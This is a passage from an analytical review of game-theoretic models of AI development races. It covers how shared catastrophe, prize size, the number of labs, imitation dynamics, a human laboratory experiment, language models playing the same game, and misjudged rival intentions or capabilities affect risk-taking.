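The discount rate affects the cutoff only when L is positive. At L = 10, raising r from 0.3 to 0.5 lowers the cutoff from 3.3 to 2 percent. The cutoff falls because an impatient firm cares less about future growth, while the further loss comes with the disaster itself. In the original model, greater patience favours pacing when the hazard rises with distance, because patient firms give more weight to the greater dangers later in the race.

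The results also depend on the assumption that the further loss grows with profits. If it were a fixed sum, equal to L times today's profit, profits would gradually outgrow it. Permanent pacing would then beat permanent racing only above about 5.4 percent at L = 10 and 1.2 percent at L = 100. The firms might do best by pacing at first and racing once they were richer.

More importantly, the calculation compares two joint outcomes but doesn't find an equilibrium. In the original model, pacing becomes an equilibrium at the same point where both firms start to prefer it, but that may not be true here. Each firm could support pacing by threatening to race forever if the other races. With a large L, however, carrying out that threat would hurt the firm that made it, so its rival might not believe it.

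The further loss affects a firm's choices only when those choices affect the danger. Tan found that the size of a shared catastrophe doesn't matter to a player who expects its rival to deploy an equally dangerous system anyway. The same is largely true of a follower in Fudenberg and Koh's model, because only the leader's capability determines the danger. The leader can reduce the danger by slowing down, at least until its rival overtakes it.

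### How much of the pressure comes from the prize

Firms can race for reasons other than wanting to beat each other. Gan tries to measure each reason in a model of three laboratories that choose what share of their computing power to devote to capability research. The race takes place during what he calls the takeoff period, which starts when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Safety knowledge accumulates over time, so a slower takeoff usually carries less risk.

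Each surviving laboratory ends up with a business worth B, and one of them also wins a prize worth 3B. Arriving a year before a given rival multiplies a laboratory's odds of winning the prize over that rival by 2.5. A catastrophe destroys all three stakes and, as in Fudenberg and Koh's model, has no other effect on the payoffs.

A racing laboratory requires an 8.3-point cut in cumulative hazard before it accepts a month's delay. The contest for the prize accounts for 7.5 of those points. The rest comes from discounting and from what Gan calls the hazard externality, which arises because each laboratory counts only its own share of the danger.

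Those figures describe the incentive for one more month. To see how much each part affects the overall risk, Gan removes the contest and the externality in turn:

| Incentives | Computing power spent on capability research | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Racing | 50% | 75% |
| No contest | 0.33% | 12% |
| No hazard externality | 3.1% | 33% |
| Neither (a common rule) | 0.06% | 6% |

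The common rule sets the research share at the level that maximises the laboratories' joint payoff, and it lengthens the takeoff period from 18 to 69 months. If the rule could delay arrival by at most 12 months, the probability of catastrophe would still be 47 percent.

Removing the contest first eliminates 63 of the 69 percentage points between racing and the common rule, or 91 percent of the gap. Removing it after the externality eliminates only 39 percent, and the average over the two orders is 65 percent. The order matters because the two forces multiply each other. A laboratory that counts only a third of the danger gives every private benefit of speed, including the prize, three times as much weight relative to the danger.

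The division also depends on how dangerous the takeoff is. Gan takes the 75 percent risk and the 18-month takeoff from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and calls his numbers illustrative. When he lowers the risk at full speed to 25 percent, the contest's share of the gap falls to 69 percent if he removes it first, 20 percent if he removes it second and 44 percent on average. If the risk is below about 12 percent, discounting and the externality alone would push the laboratories beyond the 50 percent research share that he assumes, so he no longer needs a contest to explain the race.

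The value of the prize can be converted into enmity. A winner gets 4B, a loser B and everyone 0 after a catastrophe, so e = (4B − B)/4B = 0.75. Gan varies the size of the prize while holding fixed the effect of a head start on the odds, and his results look like this when restated in terms of enmity:

| Prize | Enmity (e) | Computing power spent on capability research | Probability of catastrophe |
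|---|---|---|---|
| B | 0.5 | 8.4% | 49% |
| 3B | 0.75 | 50% | 75% |
| 9B | 0.9 | 95% (the maximum) | 81% |

A loss beyond the stake would matter in Gan's model too. Gan doesn't consider the case where a catastrophe makes each laboratory lose a further ten times its expected stake. His equilibrium condition implies that a laboratory would then accept a month's delay if it cut the hazard by at least 0.75 points, instead of 8.3. That threshold is the same as with no contest, so the risk would be about 12 percent.

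This also shows how heavily Gan's attribution to the contest depends on his assumed payoffs. If laboratories counted the further loss and still spent half of their computing power on research, the contest would have to be about 12 times as strong to explain that spending.

Gan applies his model to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, under which six companies agreed in September 2026 to audits and other safety controls but not to any limit on speed. In the model, audits can raise safety effort without changing the benefit of arriving early. Raising the share of computing power spent on safety from 5 to 25 percent lowers the risk only from 75 to 54 percent, because the laboratories offset part of the improvement by racing faster. Adding a common rule on research would lower the risk to 4 percent.

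Gan also finds that laboratories would slow to the coordinated pace if all of them published every capability finding immediately. No laboratory could then get ahead, and each one's research would advance the whole industry, so each would weigh the full danger of its own speed. He treats this result as an ideal case because laboratories actually publish late and leave things out, and foreign rivals can also read what they publish.

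### More firms in the race

In Gan's model, the risk rises from 53 percent with two laboratories to 75 percent with three, and reaches 81 percent with four or five. Each added laboratory brings its own computing power, but Gan scales the danger so that the number of laboratories alone doesn't raise it. The increase comes from incentives, since each laboratory takes into account a smaller share of the danger and has more rivals to take the prize from.

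*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) instead divides a fixed pool of resources among the firms. Each firm splits its share between speed, which improves its chance of reaching AGI first, and safety, which makes a disaster less likely but delays AGI. As the industry becomes more fragmented, firms shift resources from safety to speed, so total speed and the danger from AGI both rise.

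They also find a critical market size above which firms race even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value for them. In smaller markets, the expected value is positive. Dziuda, quoted by the public policy school where two of the researchers work, explains that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it took part in the race, so it might as well try to win (UChicago Harris, 2026).

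This result holds only if a firm can lose more in a disaster than it would earn from AGI. Otherwise, its worst outcome would be zero and its expected value could never be negative. If the loss also reaches firms outside the race, every firm has a reason to want the whole industry to slow down, but no reason to drop out alone. A large L in the earlier extension could have the same effect in an industry with many firms, where one firm's withdrawal would barely reduce the danger.

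Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but it makes AGI safer on one side of the critical size and more dangerous on the other. According to UChicago Harris, extra resources may improve safety when there are few firms, because each can then spend more on both safety and speed. Limits on computing power could therefore reduce safety in a concentrated industry. Dziuda favours limiting the number of competitors and supporting those that remain.

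Adding competitors doesn't increase recklessness in every model. In Polborn's *Competitively Irresponsible* (2025), all players choose the same level of activity, and only the most reckless player determines which levels can be equilibria. A second competitor creates the danger, but further competitors reduce recklessness. Gan's results also weaken if each new laboratory adds its own danger instead of sharing a fixed total. Each laboratory may then do less research as the number of laboratories grows, although the overall risk still rises in the cases he calculates, which go up to five laboratories.

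Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that a firm can benefit from credibly committing to go slowly, and UChicago Harris reports that competitors should respond by slowing down too. In Gan's model, whether they do depends on the prize. When one laboratory drops back a little, its rivals become more likely to win and so have more to lose in a catastrophe, which favours caution. But with three or more laboratories, each rival's chance of winning also moves closer to 50%, where a head start changes it most, and this favours speed.

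Caution prevails when the prize is more than N(N − 2) times B, where N is the number of laboratories. Equivalently, enmity e must exceed N(N − 2)/(N − 1)². Any positive enmity is enough with two laboratories, but e must exceed 0.75 with three and 0.89 with four. Below those values, rivals respond to a small act of restraint by speeding up.

Gan's baseline of three laboratories and an enmity of 0.75 is exactly on the boundary, so if one laboratory cuts its research slightly, its rivals don't respond. A large cut makes them slow down a little. If one laboratory cuts its research to the level of the common rule, the other two cut theirs from 50 to 35 percent, and the risk falls from 75 to 57 percent. That is 27 percent of the reduction the rule would achieve if it bound all three.

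## Races in which the corner-cutter alone pays for an accident

Fudenberg and Koh and Gan assume that a disaster destroys every developer's profits. An older family of models starts by assuming a private disaster, which harms only the developer that cut corners. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) introduced the basic version. *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2020) defends the assumption by arguing that AI risk, unlike the risk from climate change, falls more on individual developers and users than on everyone collectively. That is plausible for a company ruined by a faulty product, but much less so for a loss of control over AI.

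### Round payoffs and imitation

Two developers race towards a prize, B, which lies W steps away. In each round, a developer plays safe or unsafe. Safe play costs c and moves it one step forward. Unsafe play costs nothing and moves it s steps, where s is above 1. The two also divide a market worth b per round in proportion to their speeds:

| Developer | Rival | Payoff per round | With b = 4, c = 1 and s = 1.5 |
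|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | Safe | b/2 − c | 1 |
| Safe | Unsafe | b/(s + 1) − c | 0.6 |
| Unsafe | Safe | sb/(s + 1) | 2.4 |
| Unsafe | Unsafe | b/2 | 2 |

The first developer to finish takes the prize, and developers that tie split it. A winner that always played unsafe loses everything with probability p, and one that played unsafe half the time loses everything with probability p/2. In the full model, unsafe developers may also be caught and lose a round's income, but the calculations below set the chance of this to zero.

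Developers in this model choose strategies by imitation rather than by working out the best one. They belong to a large population and race in pairs. From time to time, one developer compares its average payoff with another's and copies the other's strategy with probability 1/(1 + exp(−βd)), where d is how much more the other earns and β is how strongly payoffs guide imitation. At β = 0.1, a developer copies a strategy that earns 10 more about 73 percent of the time. The strategies are always safe, always unsafe and conditionally safe, which means starting safe and then copying the rival's last move.

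Developers in the model imitate one another instead of choosing deliberately, but their payoffs stay fixed. Competition could also select among real companies with different goals, which the model doesn't include.

### When the prize is close

If the prize is large and the race is short, income from the individual rounds hardly matters. We can then measure payoffs per round in units of B/W. Two safe developers get 0.5 each. Two unsafe ones finish s times sooner, so each gets (1 − p)s/2. An unsafe developer facing a safe one takes the whole prize and gets (1 − p)s, while its rival gets almost nothing.

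Unsafe play is harmful, in the sense that developers earn less on average than if all were safe, when

p > 1 − 1/s.

Whether it spreads is a separate question. In a large population, safety has the advantage if it earns more against a rival that is equally likely to be safe or unsafe. That requires 0.5 to exceed (1 − p)(s + s/2), or

p > 1 − 1/(3s).

With s = 1.5, the two thresholds are 33 and 78 percent. Unsafe play spreads below 33 percent, where developers earn more for it, and safety spreads above 78 percent. Between the thresholds, unsafe play spreads even though it leaves developers worse off. Han and colleagues call this range the dilemma zone and recommend regulation there.

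The dilemma zone contains both games introduced earlier, the prisoner's dilemma and the trust dilemma, although Han and colleagues don't divide it that way. At p = 60 percent, a developer facing a safe rival earns 0.6 by playing unsafe and 0.5 by playing safe. Against an unsafe rival, it earns 0.3 by playing unsafe and 0 by playing safe, so the game is a prisoner's dilemma. Above 67 percent, a developer facing a safe rival earns more by playing safe, and the game becomes a trust dilemma. Imitation still leads to mutual unsafe play until p reaches 78 percent.

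The lower threshold depends on Han and colleagues' choice to average payoffs over the rounds of a race, which makes a prize count for more if it arrives sooner. If developers cared only about the total payoff, two unsafe developers would each expect (1 − p)/2 of the prize, compared with 1/2 for two safe ones, and any risk at all would make unsafe play harmful. The advice to leave low-risk races unregulated therefore depends on the assumption that early arrival is valuable in itself.

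In a winner-takes-all race where an accident harms only the developer that causes it, a loser gets nothing whether or not the winner has an accident. The same is true in Armstrong and colleagues' model at maximum enmity (e = 1), where a loser gets 0 whether the winner succeeds safely or causes a disaster. A private disaster in a winner-takes-all race is therefore equivalent to a shared disaster among developers that place no value on a rival's success.

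Han and colleagues find that with five developers instead of two, the dilemma zone stretches from 33 to 94 percent, because one unsafe developer is enough to take the prize from all the safe ones. Later work keeps these payoffs but changes the setting. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues, 2020) places developers on networks. Unsafe play is about as common as before when everyone has the same number of rivals, but much rarer when a few developers have many rivals and most have few. In the 2020 paper on incentives, safe developers can punish unsafe ones by slowing them down, but this also slows the punishers. If the punishment stops both, the unsafe developer never collects the prize, and safety prevails at every p above 1 − 1/s. This eliminates the dilemma zone, although Han and colleagues warn that punishment can also suppress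 innovation.

### When the prize is distant

In a very long race, the prize is small compared with the income from the rounds. With the values in the table, two safe developers earn 1 per round and two unsafe ones earn 2(1 − p), so developers earn more when everyone is unsafe if p is below 50 percent. But the conditionally safe strategy has the advantage over unsafe play once p exceeds 25 percent. Han and colleagues conclude that developers are too cautious when p is between 25 and 50 percent, and that regulators should encourage them to take risks in this range.

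This conclusion relies on two assumptions about who bears the loss from an accident. The first is that only winners can have a setback. A conditionally safe developer that meets an unsafe one cuts corners in every round but the first, yet it bears no risk because it finishes slightly behind. If it bore the same risk as its rival, it would have the advantage only when that risk exceeded 50 percent, and developers would no longer be too cautious by this measure.

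The other assumption is that setbacks harm nobody outside the race. If outsiders also lose H per round from each setback, and we count that loss along with the developers' payoffs, mutual unsafe play is worth 2(1 − p) − pH, which is less than 1 when p exceeds 1/(2 + H). If outsiders lose as much as the developer does (H = 2), the threshold falls from 50 to 25 percent. Conditional safety starts to prevail at that same level of risk, so there is no reason to encourage risk.

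Han and colleagues also test a version in which a safe rival loses some or all of its gains when an accident happens. In a short race the thresholds don't change, because a safe developer that has lost the prize has few gains left to lose. In a long race, sharing the damage makes unsafe play more common. Developers imitate strategies based on their relative success, and safety looks less successful when accidents also hurt safe developers.

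In this version, an unsafe developer's accident does not harm its unsafe rival. If either accident ruined both developers, and the accidents were independent, two unsafe developers in a short race would each get (1 − p)²s/2. With s = 1.5, unsafe play would then be harmful when the accident risk exceeded about 18 percent, rather than 33 percent, and it would spread only when the risk was below about 71 percent, rather than 78 percent.

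### A laboratory race with a prize of 100

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* turns the model into a game for two people. It lasts at least five rounds, and after the fifth and every later round it ends with a probability of 20 percent, which makes nine rounds on average. The round payoffs are those in the table above, and the winner gets 100. Unlike in the original model, unsafe play doesn't shorten the race, so only totals matter. Over a whole race, a player who always makes the same choice can expect:

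| | Rival always safe | Rival always unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Always safe | 59 | 5.4 |
| Always unsafe | 121.6 × (1 − p) | 68 × (1 − p) |

Mutual safety is stable if 59 ≥ 121.6(1 − p), or p ≥ 0.515. Mutual unsafe play is stable if 68(1 − p) ≥ 5.4, or p ≤ 0.921. When p is between those values, both are stable, as in a trust dilemma.

The paper doesn't vary the prize, but its payoffs are easy to recalculate for any B. Mutual safety is stable when

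p ≥ 1 − (9 + B/2)/(B + 21.6),

and mutual unsafe play is stable when

p ≤ 1 − 5.4/(18 + B/2).

| Prize (B) | Mutual safety is stable when p is at least | Mutual unsafe play is stable when p is at most | Imitation favours safety when p is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 58% | 70% | 64% |
| 20 | 54% | 81% | 65% |
| 100 | 51.5% | 92% | 66% |
| 1,000 | 50.2% | 99% | 67% |

A larger prize makes both outcomes stable over a wider range. It tempts a player to overtake a safe rival, but an unsafe winner may lose the prize in an accident, and a safe player already expects half of it. Against an unsafe rival, a safe player has no chance of the prize, so a larger one strengthens the incentive to cut corners. The last column again assumes a rival equally likely to be safe or unsafe, and there the two effects nearly cancel. To predict the effect of a larger prize, one would therefore need to know what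 the players expect of each other.

The two stability thresholds stay the same if a setback ruins both players, as long as each unsafe winner's setback is independent. A player whose rival has a setback loses everything whatever it chose, so its choice matters only when the rival escapes, and then the comparison is the same as with a private disaster. The imitation threshold does fall, from 66 to about 59 percent with a prize of 100, because unsafe play now has an advantage against an unsafe rival only when that rival escapes. Mutual safety becomes better for both players when p is above 7 percent, instead of 13 percent. Finishing second also no longer protects a player, as it does when the disaster is private.

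Mutual safety is fragile for another reason. Suppose a player cuts corners once, in the first round, and then copies its rival. Against a rival that is always safe, it stays half a step ahead and takes the whole prize while running very little risk. Even when p is 90 percent, its expected payoff is about 97, compared with 59 from staying safe. Unconditional safety is therefore never an equilibrium once players can use such strategies. Among the four strategies in the paper (the three above and this one), the equilibrium is to start unsafe when p is 10 or 60 percent, and to start safe and copy the rival when p is 90 percent.

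### What the participants did

The researchers recruited 471 people online, of whom 340 completed the experiment. Each played a company in a race for "technological supremacy" and saw the rival's choices, earnings and progress after each round. Participants received £2 for taking part and a bonus that depended on their earnings, with the prize worth another £2. The maximum setback probability was 10, 60 or 90 percent.

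| Setback probability | Predicted unsafe choices | Observed unsafe choices |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 99% | 64% |
| 60% | 98% | 56% |
| 90% | 2% | 56% |

The predictions reported in *Humans Are More Diverse* come from the four-strategy model with strong imitation. The observed figures cover choices from the second round on.

People given fixed money payoffs did not play as predicted. They were too cautious when the risk was low and far too reckless when it was high. At 90 percent risk, a winner who played unsafe as often as the average participant had about an even chance of losing everything. The researchers had predicted that people would play more safely at 90 percent than at 60 percent, but found no difference. A player's choice among six gambles before the race, a standard measure of attitude to risk, did not predict unsafe play either.

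The researchers added the 10 percent treatment later, after seeing that behaviour didn't match their original model. In a simple comparison, its participants were significantly less safe than the others. The difference was no longer significant in regressions that accounted for the pairing of players and their personal characteristics. The groups also differed in nationality, with South Africans making up 69 percent of the 10 percent group and 23 percent of the 60 percent group.

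The evolutionary model can come close to the observed rates, but only if imitation is very weak (β = 0.01) and players often switch strategies at random. At that setting, a player who sees another earn 50 more copies that player's strategy 62 percent of the time, not far above the 50 percent expected if payoffs had no effect. The fit therefore supports the conclusion that payoffs explain little of the behaviour more than it supports the model.

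The rival's previous choice mattered more. The odds of an unsafe choice were more than twice as high after the rival had played unsafe. Some of this may reflect pairs that were reckless from the start. In the preregistered type of analysis, which allows for such differences between pairs, the estimate for a player who had just played safe was less than half as large and narrowly missed statistical significance.

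The evidence that falling behind makes people reckless is weaker than the paper's title implies. After a round in which both players had been safe, each step of lead lowered a player's odds of choosing unsafe by about 26 percent. But after a round in which the player had been unsafe, leaders were estimated to be slightly more likely to choose unsafe again. A regression that doesn't separate these situations shows no clear effect of being behind, and if anything, players who were behind were less likely to choose unsafe. Unsafe play also creates a lead, which makes cause and effect hard to tell apart. And since every participant had a rival, the experiment can't show how much of the recklessness came from competition.

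### What money payoffs leave out

Players may have been reckless at 90 percent because people like to win. A winner who suffered a setback lost the money but had still won. Suppose a player values winning itself at V and a tie at half that. Against a rival that is always safe, staying safe is worth 59 + V/2 and always cutting corners is worth 12.16 + V, so cutting corners is better once V exceeds about 94 units, or £1.87. A modest wish to beat a stranger is therefore enough to reverse the prediction. This wish acts like extra enmity, which the experimenters didn't put into the payoffs and couldn't remove.

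A wish to win can't explain the caution at 10 percent, where always playing unsafe has an expected payoff at least £0.95 higher than always playing safe, whatever the rival does. Some participants may have disliked choosing an option labelled "UNSAFE". Others may have noticed that once ahead, they could play safe without losing much. Against a rival that is always safe, playing unsafe just once earns about 109, almost the same as playing unsafe in every round. The overall rate of safe choices therefore doesn't measure how much money people gave up.

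Confusion could explain both departures. Although participants had to pass a comprehension test, their choices were close to an even split in every treatment and nearly identical at 60 and 90 percent. Neutral labels would show how much the word "unsafe" mattered, and a computer opponent would show whether people wanted to beat another person. Without these comparisons, the experiment shows that the money payoffs predicted behaviour poorly, but not which preferences they left out.

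### Language models in the same race

*Humans Are More Diverse* has language models play the same game, each against a copy of itself. Over the first five rounds, GPT-5-nano was unsafe 17 percent of the time, Claude Sonnet 5 22 percent, Claude Opus 5 33 percent and GPT-5.4-nano 54 percent, compared with 56 percent for people. The three Gemini models ranged from 73 to 83 percent.

GPT-5.4-nano was about as unsafe as people were on average, but the rival's last move, which best predicted people's choices, did little to predict the model's. Claude Opus 5 responded most sharply to the payoffs, playing unsafe almost always at a 10 percent risk and almost never at 90 percent. GPT-5-nano was mostly safe at every risk level, even where unsafe play had a much higher payoff. When the researchers sorted the games into eleven common patterns of play, people showed all eleven, while 95 percent of GPT-5-nano's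 games fell into three.

How well the models understood the game is unclear. The researchers tested comprehension in detail on only one model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which is small and older than the seven in the comparison. It recalled the rules correctly 97 percent of the time but calculated expected payoffs correctly only 17 percent of the time. Its choices in the race also changed with the story around the game and with the letter that stood for "safe", although the payoffs were the same. A model that plays this way isn't maximising its payoffs, so its choices are poor evidence about how a developer with those payoffs would act.

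The researchers also told models how willing their company's executive was to take risks, using six levels adapted from the gambles the human participants faced. From the lowest level to the highest, unsafe play rose by 50 to 98 percentage points in the seven models they tested this way. Among the human participants, measured attitude to risk had almost no relation to unsafe play. The instruction changed none of the game's payoffs but had a much larger effect on most models than raising the setback probability from 10 to 90 percent.

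## When developers misjudge what their rivals want

In the laboratory race, both players had the same money payoffs and knew it. Real developers have to guess what their rivals want. Two developers that both prefer restraint may race because each doubts that the other does, and they may never learn from the race that they were wrong.

### How sure a developer has to be

In the trust dilemma described at the start, each developer gets 3 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. A developer therefore holds back only if it believes the probability q that its rival will hold back is at least one half. If both developers put q at 40 percent, each expects 1.2 from restraint and 1.4 from racing. Both race and get 1, although both would have preferred mutual restraint, which gives each of them 3.

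A developer can race even when it is fairly confident that its rival prefers mutual restraint. Suppose it is 80 percent sure of this, but thinks that such a rival would trust it enough to hold back only 60 percent of the time. If any other kind of rival would race, the chance that the rival holds back is 0.8 × 0.6, or 48 percent, which is just too low for the developer to hold back as well.

In *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, Jervis (1978) describes the same problem using Rousseau's story of a stag hunt. The hunters can catch a stag if they all stay at their posts, but any of them might leave to chase a rabbit. A hunter may fear that another doesn't understand the situation, can't resist a rabbit or distrusts someone else in the group. If he voices this fear, the others become more likely to leave, which gives him more reason to leave too.

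The one-half threshold comes from two possible mistakes. A developer that trusts a racing rival gets 0 instead of 1, and a developer that races against a restrained rival gets 2 instead of 3. Call the loss from misplaced trust a and the loss from misplaced suspicion b. Restraint is the better choice when

q > a/(a + b).

Here a and b are both 1. If the payoff for holding back alone were −8 instead of 0, a would be 9 and the threshold would rise to 90 percent. Jervis considers the fear of being exploited the strongest force behind such dilemmas, and illustrates it with the American debate over a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb. Opponents thought the United States could safely let the Soviet Union gain a lead, while supporters thought a Soviet lead would almost certainly bring catastrophe, so the two sides could have disagreed about the programme even if they had agreed completely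 about Soviet intentions.

Katzke and Futerman use two sets of payoffs with very different thresholds. Their payoff table gives the threshold of one ninth mentioned earlier, because wrongly trusting a rival lowers the payoff by 1 and wrongly suspecting one lowers it by 8. In another example, the United States is about to build superintelligence and is 90 percent sure that it can control it. If it holds back, there is a 20 percent chance that China will build it, and the United States regards Chinese dominance as no better than losing control. Building therefore gives a 90 percent chance of avoiding the worst outcome, and holding back gives an 80 percent chance. The United States would hold back only if it were more than 90 percent sure that China would too.

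The next table puts these payoffs on one scale, with mutual restraint at 1 and restraint alone at 0.

| Payoffs | Racing alone | Mutual racing | Confidence needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Katzke and Futerman's table | 0.2 | 0.1 | 11% |
| The trust dilemma above | 0.67 | 0.33 | 50% |
| Katzke and Futerman's example | 0.9 | 0.9 | 90% |

On this scale, a payoff of 0.2 for racing alone means racing against a restrained rival is as bad as an 80 percent chance of being at that rival's mercy. The example includes only the risk of losing control, but the paper's case for a trust dilemma also includes the risks of war and a seizure of power at home. Katzke and Futerman's claim that imperfect verification would be enough therefore depends on those other risks being very large.

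### What racing reveals about a rival

A developer that sees its rival racing may conclude that the rival wants to win, but a developer that prefers restraint also races when it has enough doubt about what its rival will do.

Suppose a fraction g of possible rivals prefer winning to mutual restraint and always race. Of the others, a fraction f race out of doubt. If a developer sees its rival racing, the probability that the rival prefers to win is

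g/(g + (1 − g)f).

With g = 0.4, the results are:

| Share of restraint-preferring rivals that race out of doubt (f) | Chance that a racing rival prefers to win |
|---|---|
| 100% | 40% |
| 50% | 57% |
| 10% | 87% |
| 0% | 100% |

In the first row, a developer that sees its rival race learns nothing about the rival's values, because every rival would have raced. Two developers that both prefer restraint could therefore race to the end without either having any reason to change its mind. In the second row, seeing the rival race lowers the chance that it prefers restraint from 60 to 43 percent. At 60 percent, a developer could have held back if it expected every restraint-preferring rival to do the same, but at 43 percent that expectation is no longer enough.

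Kydd (1997), in *Game Theory and the Spiral Model*, applies this kind of reasoning to a model of an arms race. Each of two states either is greedy or wants only security, and private intelligence makes it more or less suspicious of the other. In one equilibrium, trusting security seekers don't build arms, which reveals that they are peaceful, but fearful ones build just as greedy states do. A state that sees its rival building therefore has good reason to become more afraid. Kydd shows that such spirals of suspicion, which other researchers had often blamed on psychological bias, can arise between states that reason perfectly.

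Bias can make the spiral worse. A developer that doesn't realise it looks threatening will underestimate f and read too much into its rival's behaviour. In Jervis's example from before the First World War, Britain saw its navy as purely defensive and objected to the German fleet as a weapon aimed at Britain. It was right about the German fleet, but often overlooked that its own navy could seize German colonies and trade in any quarrel. Jervis calls this the security dilemma, in which many of the steps a state takes to protect itself make others less safe.

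*The Security Dilemma Revisited* (1997) summarises Jervis's spiral model as a process in which states that seek only security drive each other into competition and strain their relations. The strain may also change what the states want, an effect separate from the change in beliefs described here.

### Misjudged enmity in the precipice model

In "Racing to the Precipice", Armstrong and colleagues give every team the same enmity, which all teams know. This section extends their model to let a developer misjudge its rival's enmity, even when all capabilities are public.

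With public information, the leader's safety level of Δ/e is the highest that won't tempt the laggard to overtake, so the e in it is the laggard's. The leader's own enmity plays no part, and its safety level is

s = Δ/(the laggard's enmity as the leader perceives it),

up to a maximum of 1.

Suppose the leader's capability is 0.8 and the laggard's is 0.5, so the lead is 0.3, and the laggard's true enmity is 0.4. A leader that knows this chooses a safety level of 0.3/0.4, or 0.75, and the risk of disaster is 25 percent. If the leader wrongly thinks the laggard's enmity is 1, it chooses a safety level of 0.3 and the risk rises to 70 percent, even though the technology and both developers' capabilities and values are unchanged.

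The mistake lowers the leader's expected payoff from 0.75 to 0.3 and the laggard's from 0.45 to 0.18. The leader wins, as it expected, so it gets no sign that it was wrong.

Trusting too much is dangerous as well, but less so in this example:

| Leader's belief about the laggard's enmity (true value 0.4) | Leader's safety level | Winner | Risk of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3 | Leader | 70% |
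| 0.6 | 0.5 | Leader | 50% |
| 0.4 | 0.75 | Leader | 25% |
| 0.3 | 1 | Laggard | 30% to 55% |

In the last row, the leader gives up so much speed that the laggard wins. If the laggard foresees the mistake, it only needs to lower its safety level to just under 0.7, which gives a risk of about 30 percent. If the laggard instead expects the leader to choose 0.75, it chooses 0.45 and wins by accident, with a risk of 55 percent.

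A leader that is unsure of the laggard's enmity doesn't have to assume the worst. Suppose it thinks the enmity is either 0.4 or 1, and it must commit to a safety level before the laggard chooses. With a safety level of 0.3, it wins either way. With 0.75, it wins only if the laggard's enmity is 0.4, because a laggard with enmity 1 would overtake it by choosing a safety level just under 0.45. Even a leader that places no value on a rival's success has a higher expected payoff at 0.75, unless it thinks the chance of facing the more hostile laggard is above 60 percent. If the two kinds of laggard are equally likely, the risk is 40 percent when the leader chooses 0.75, compared with 70 percent when it assumes the worst and chooses 0.3.

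The laggard would like to convince the leader that its enmity is low, but saying so isn't enough, because a more hostile laggard has a greater incentive to make the same claim. If the leader lowers its estimate from 1 to 0.4, a laggard whose enmity really is 0.4 gains 0.27, while one with an enmity of 1 gains almost 0.45 because it can now overtake the leader.

### Misjudged capability

Some of the best-known mistakes in technology races were about a rival's capabilities rather than its goals. The two kinds of mistake require different evidence to correct. A count of a state's missiles can correct a wrong estimate of its capabilities, but it is much weaker evidence of why the state built them.

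In the example above, suppose the leader knows that the laggard's enmity is 0.4 but misjudges its own lead of 0.3. If it thinks the lead is only 0.1, it chooses a safety level of 0.25, and the risk rises from 25 to 75 percent. If it thinks it is 0.1 behind, the risk is 85 percent. But if it thinks it is 0.5 behind, it chooses the laggard's safety level of 0.6, and the risk is 40 percent. The leader still wins in all three cases. Overestimating a rival is therefore most dangerous when it makes the race look close.

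Emery-Xu and colleagues use the missile gap of the 1950s as a case of misjudged capability. The US Air Force estimated that the Soviet Union would have hundreds of intercontinental missiles as early as 1959. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, boasted that his factories were turning them out like sausages, which he later acknowledged was a bluff. By 1961, when the Americans learned that the estimates were wrong, the United States had 40 of these missiles and the Soviet Union had 4.

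The overestimate is well established, but it explains less of the American build-up than Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest. By their own figures, the United States had 40 missiles when it discovered the mistake and more than 1,000 by 1965. Some of those were presumably already on order, but most of the growth came after the correction. The case also shows haste more clearly than neglect of safety. The Air Force thought the United States was far behind, and in the public-information version of the model, being far behind would make a state more careful. The missile gap fits the private-information version better, because there weak states take the largest risks.

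The feared German atomic bomb is a cleaner case, because the Allies had little reason to doubt that Hitler's government would use one. They misjudged how close Germany was to building it. Albert Einstein said in 1947 that he would have done nothing for the American bomb if he had known that Germany would fail. Emery-Xu and colleagues cite uncertainty about German progress as part of the reason that the United States put development ahead of safety. That uncertainty can help explain why the project began and moved so fast, but not the decision to go ahead with the first test in July 1945, because Germany had surrendered in May.

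Correcting a mistake about capability can also speed up a race. Before the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in October 1957, President Eisenhower gave the American satellite programme a low priority, partly because his government underestimated Soviet progress. The launch showed that the Soviet Union was ahead and that the race was close. Eisenhower then made the programme a priority, and the United States launched its first satellite four months after Sputnik.

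### Is the race between the United States and China a trust dilemma?

Katzke and Futerman direct their argument at people who think the United States must build superintelligence before China does. For the sake of argument, they accept these people's assumptions that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage and that states act mainly to survive. They argue that a weapon that powerful would give rivals a reason to attack before it was finished, would be catastrophic if it escaped control, and would let whoever ran it dominate their own country. A state that cares most about survival should therefore prefer that nobody builds superintelligence, and would build it only if it expected a rival to do so.

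The argument is stronger as an account of what the United States should want than of what China wants, because a supporter of racing can hold that the United States wants security and that China wants to dominate. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum report that the most common fear among supporters is that an authoritarian state would use the technology to achieve lasting world domination. Anyone who believes this about China rejects the assumption that both states are security seekers, so the trust dilemma doesn't follow from their premises.

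Katzke and Futerman also suggest that two states could build trust by showing each other that they are rational. But a rational player in a trust dilemma races if it expects its rival to race. Each state would also have to show that it expects restraint, and that it values mutual restraint more than winning.

How much these beliefs matter depends on enmity. In the moratorium model of Roussel and colleagues, at the lower of the two uncertainty levels plotted in the paper, evenly matched states face a trust dilemma only when enmity is between about 0.10 and 0.39. Within that range, the model's formulas imply these thresholds:

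| Enmity (e) | Confidence in the rival's restraint needed for a pause |
|---|---|
| 0.15 | 15% |
| 0.2 | 31% |
| 0.3 | 66% |
| 0.35 | 85% |

Outside that range, a state's beliefs about its rival don't affect its choice. Better information can help most near the top of the range, where a state needs to be almost certain of its rival.

### Can talk of a race create one?

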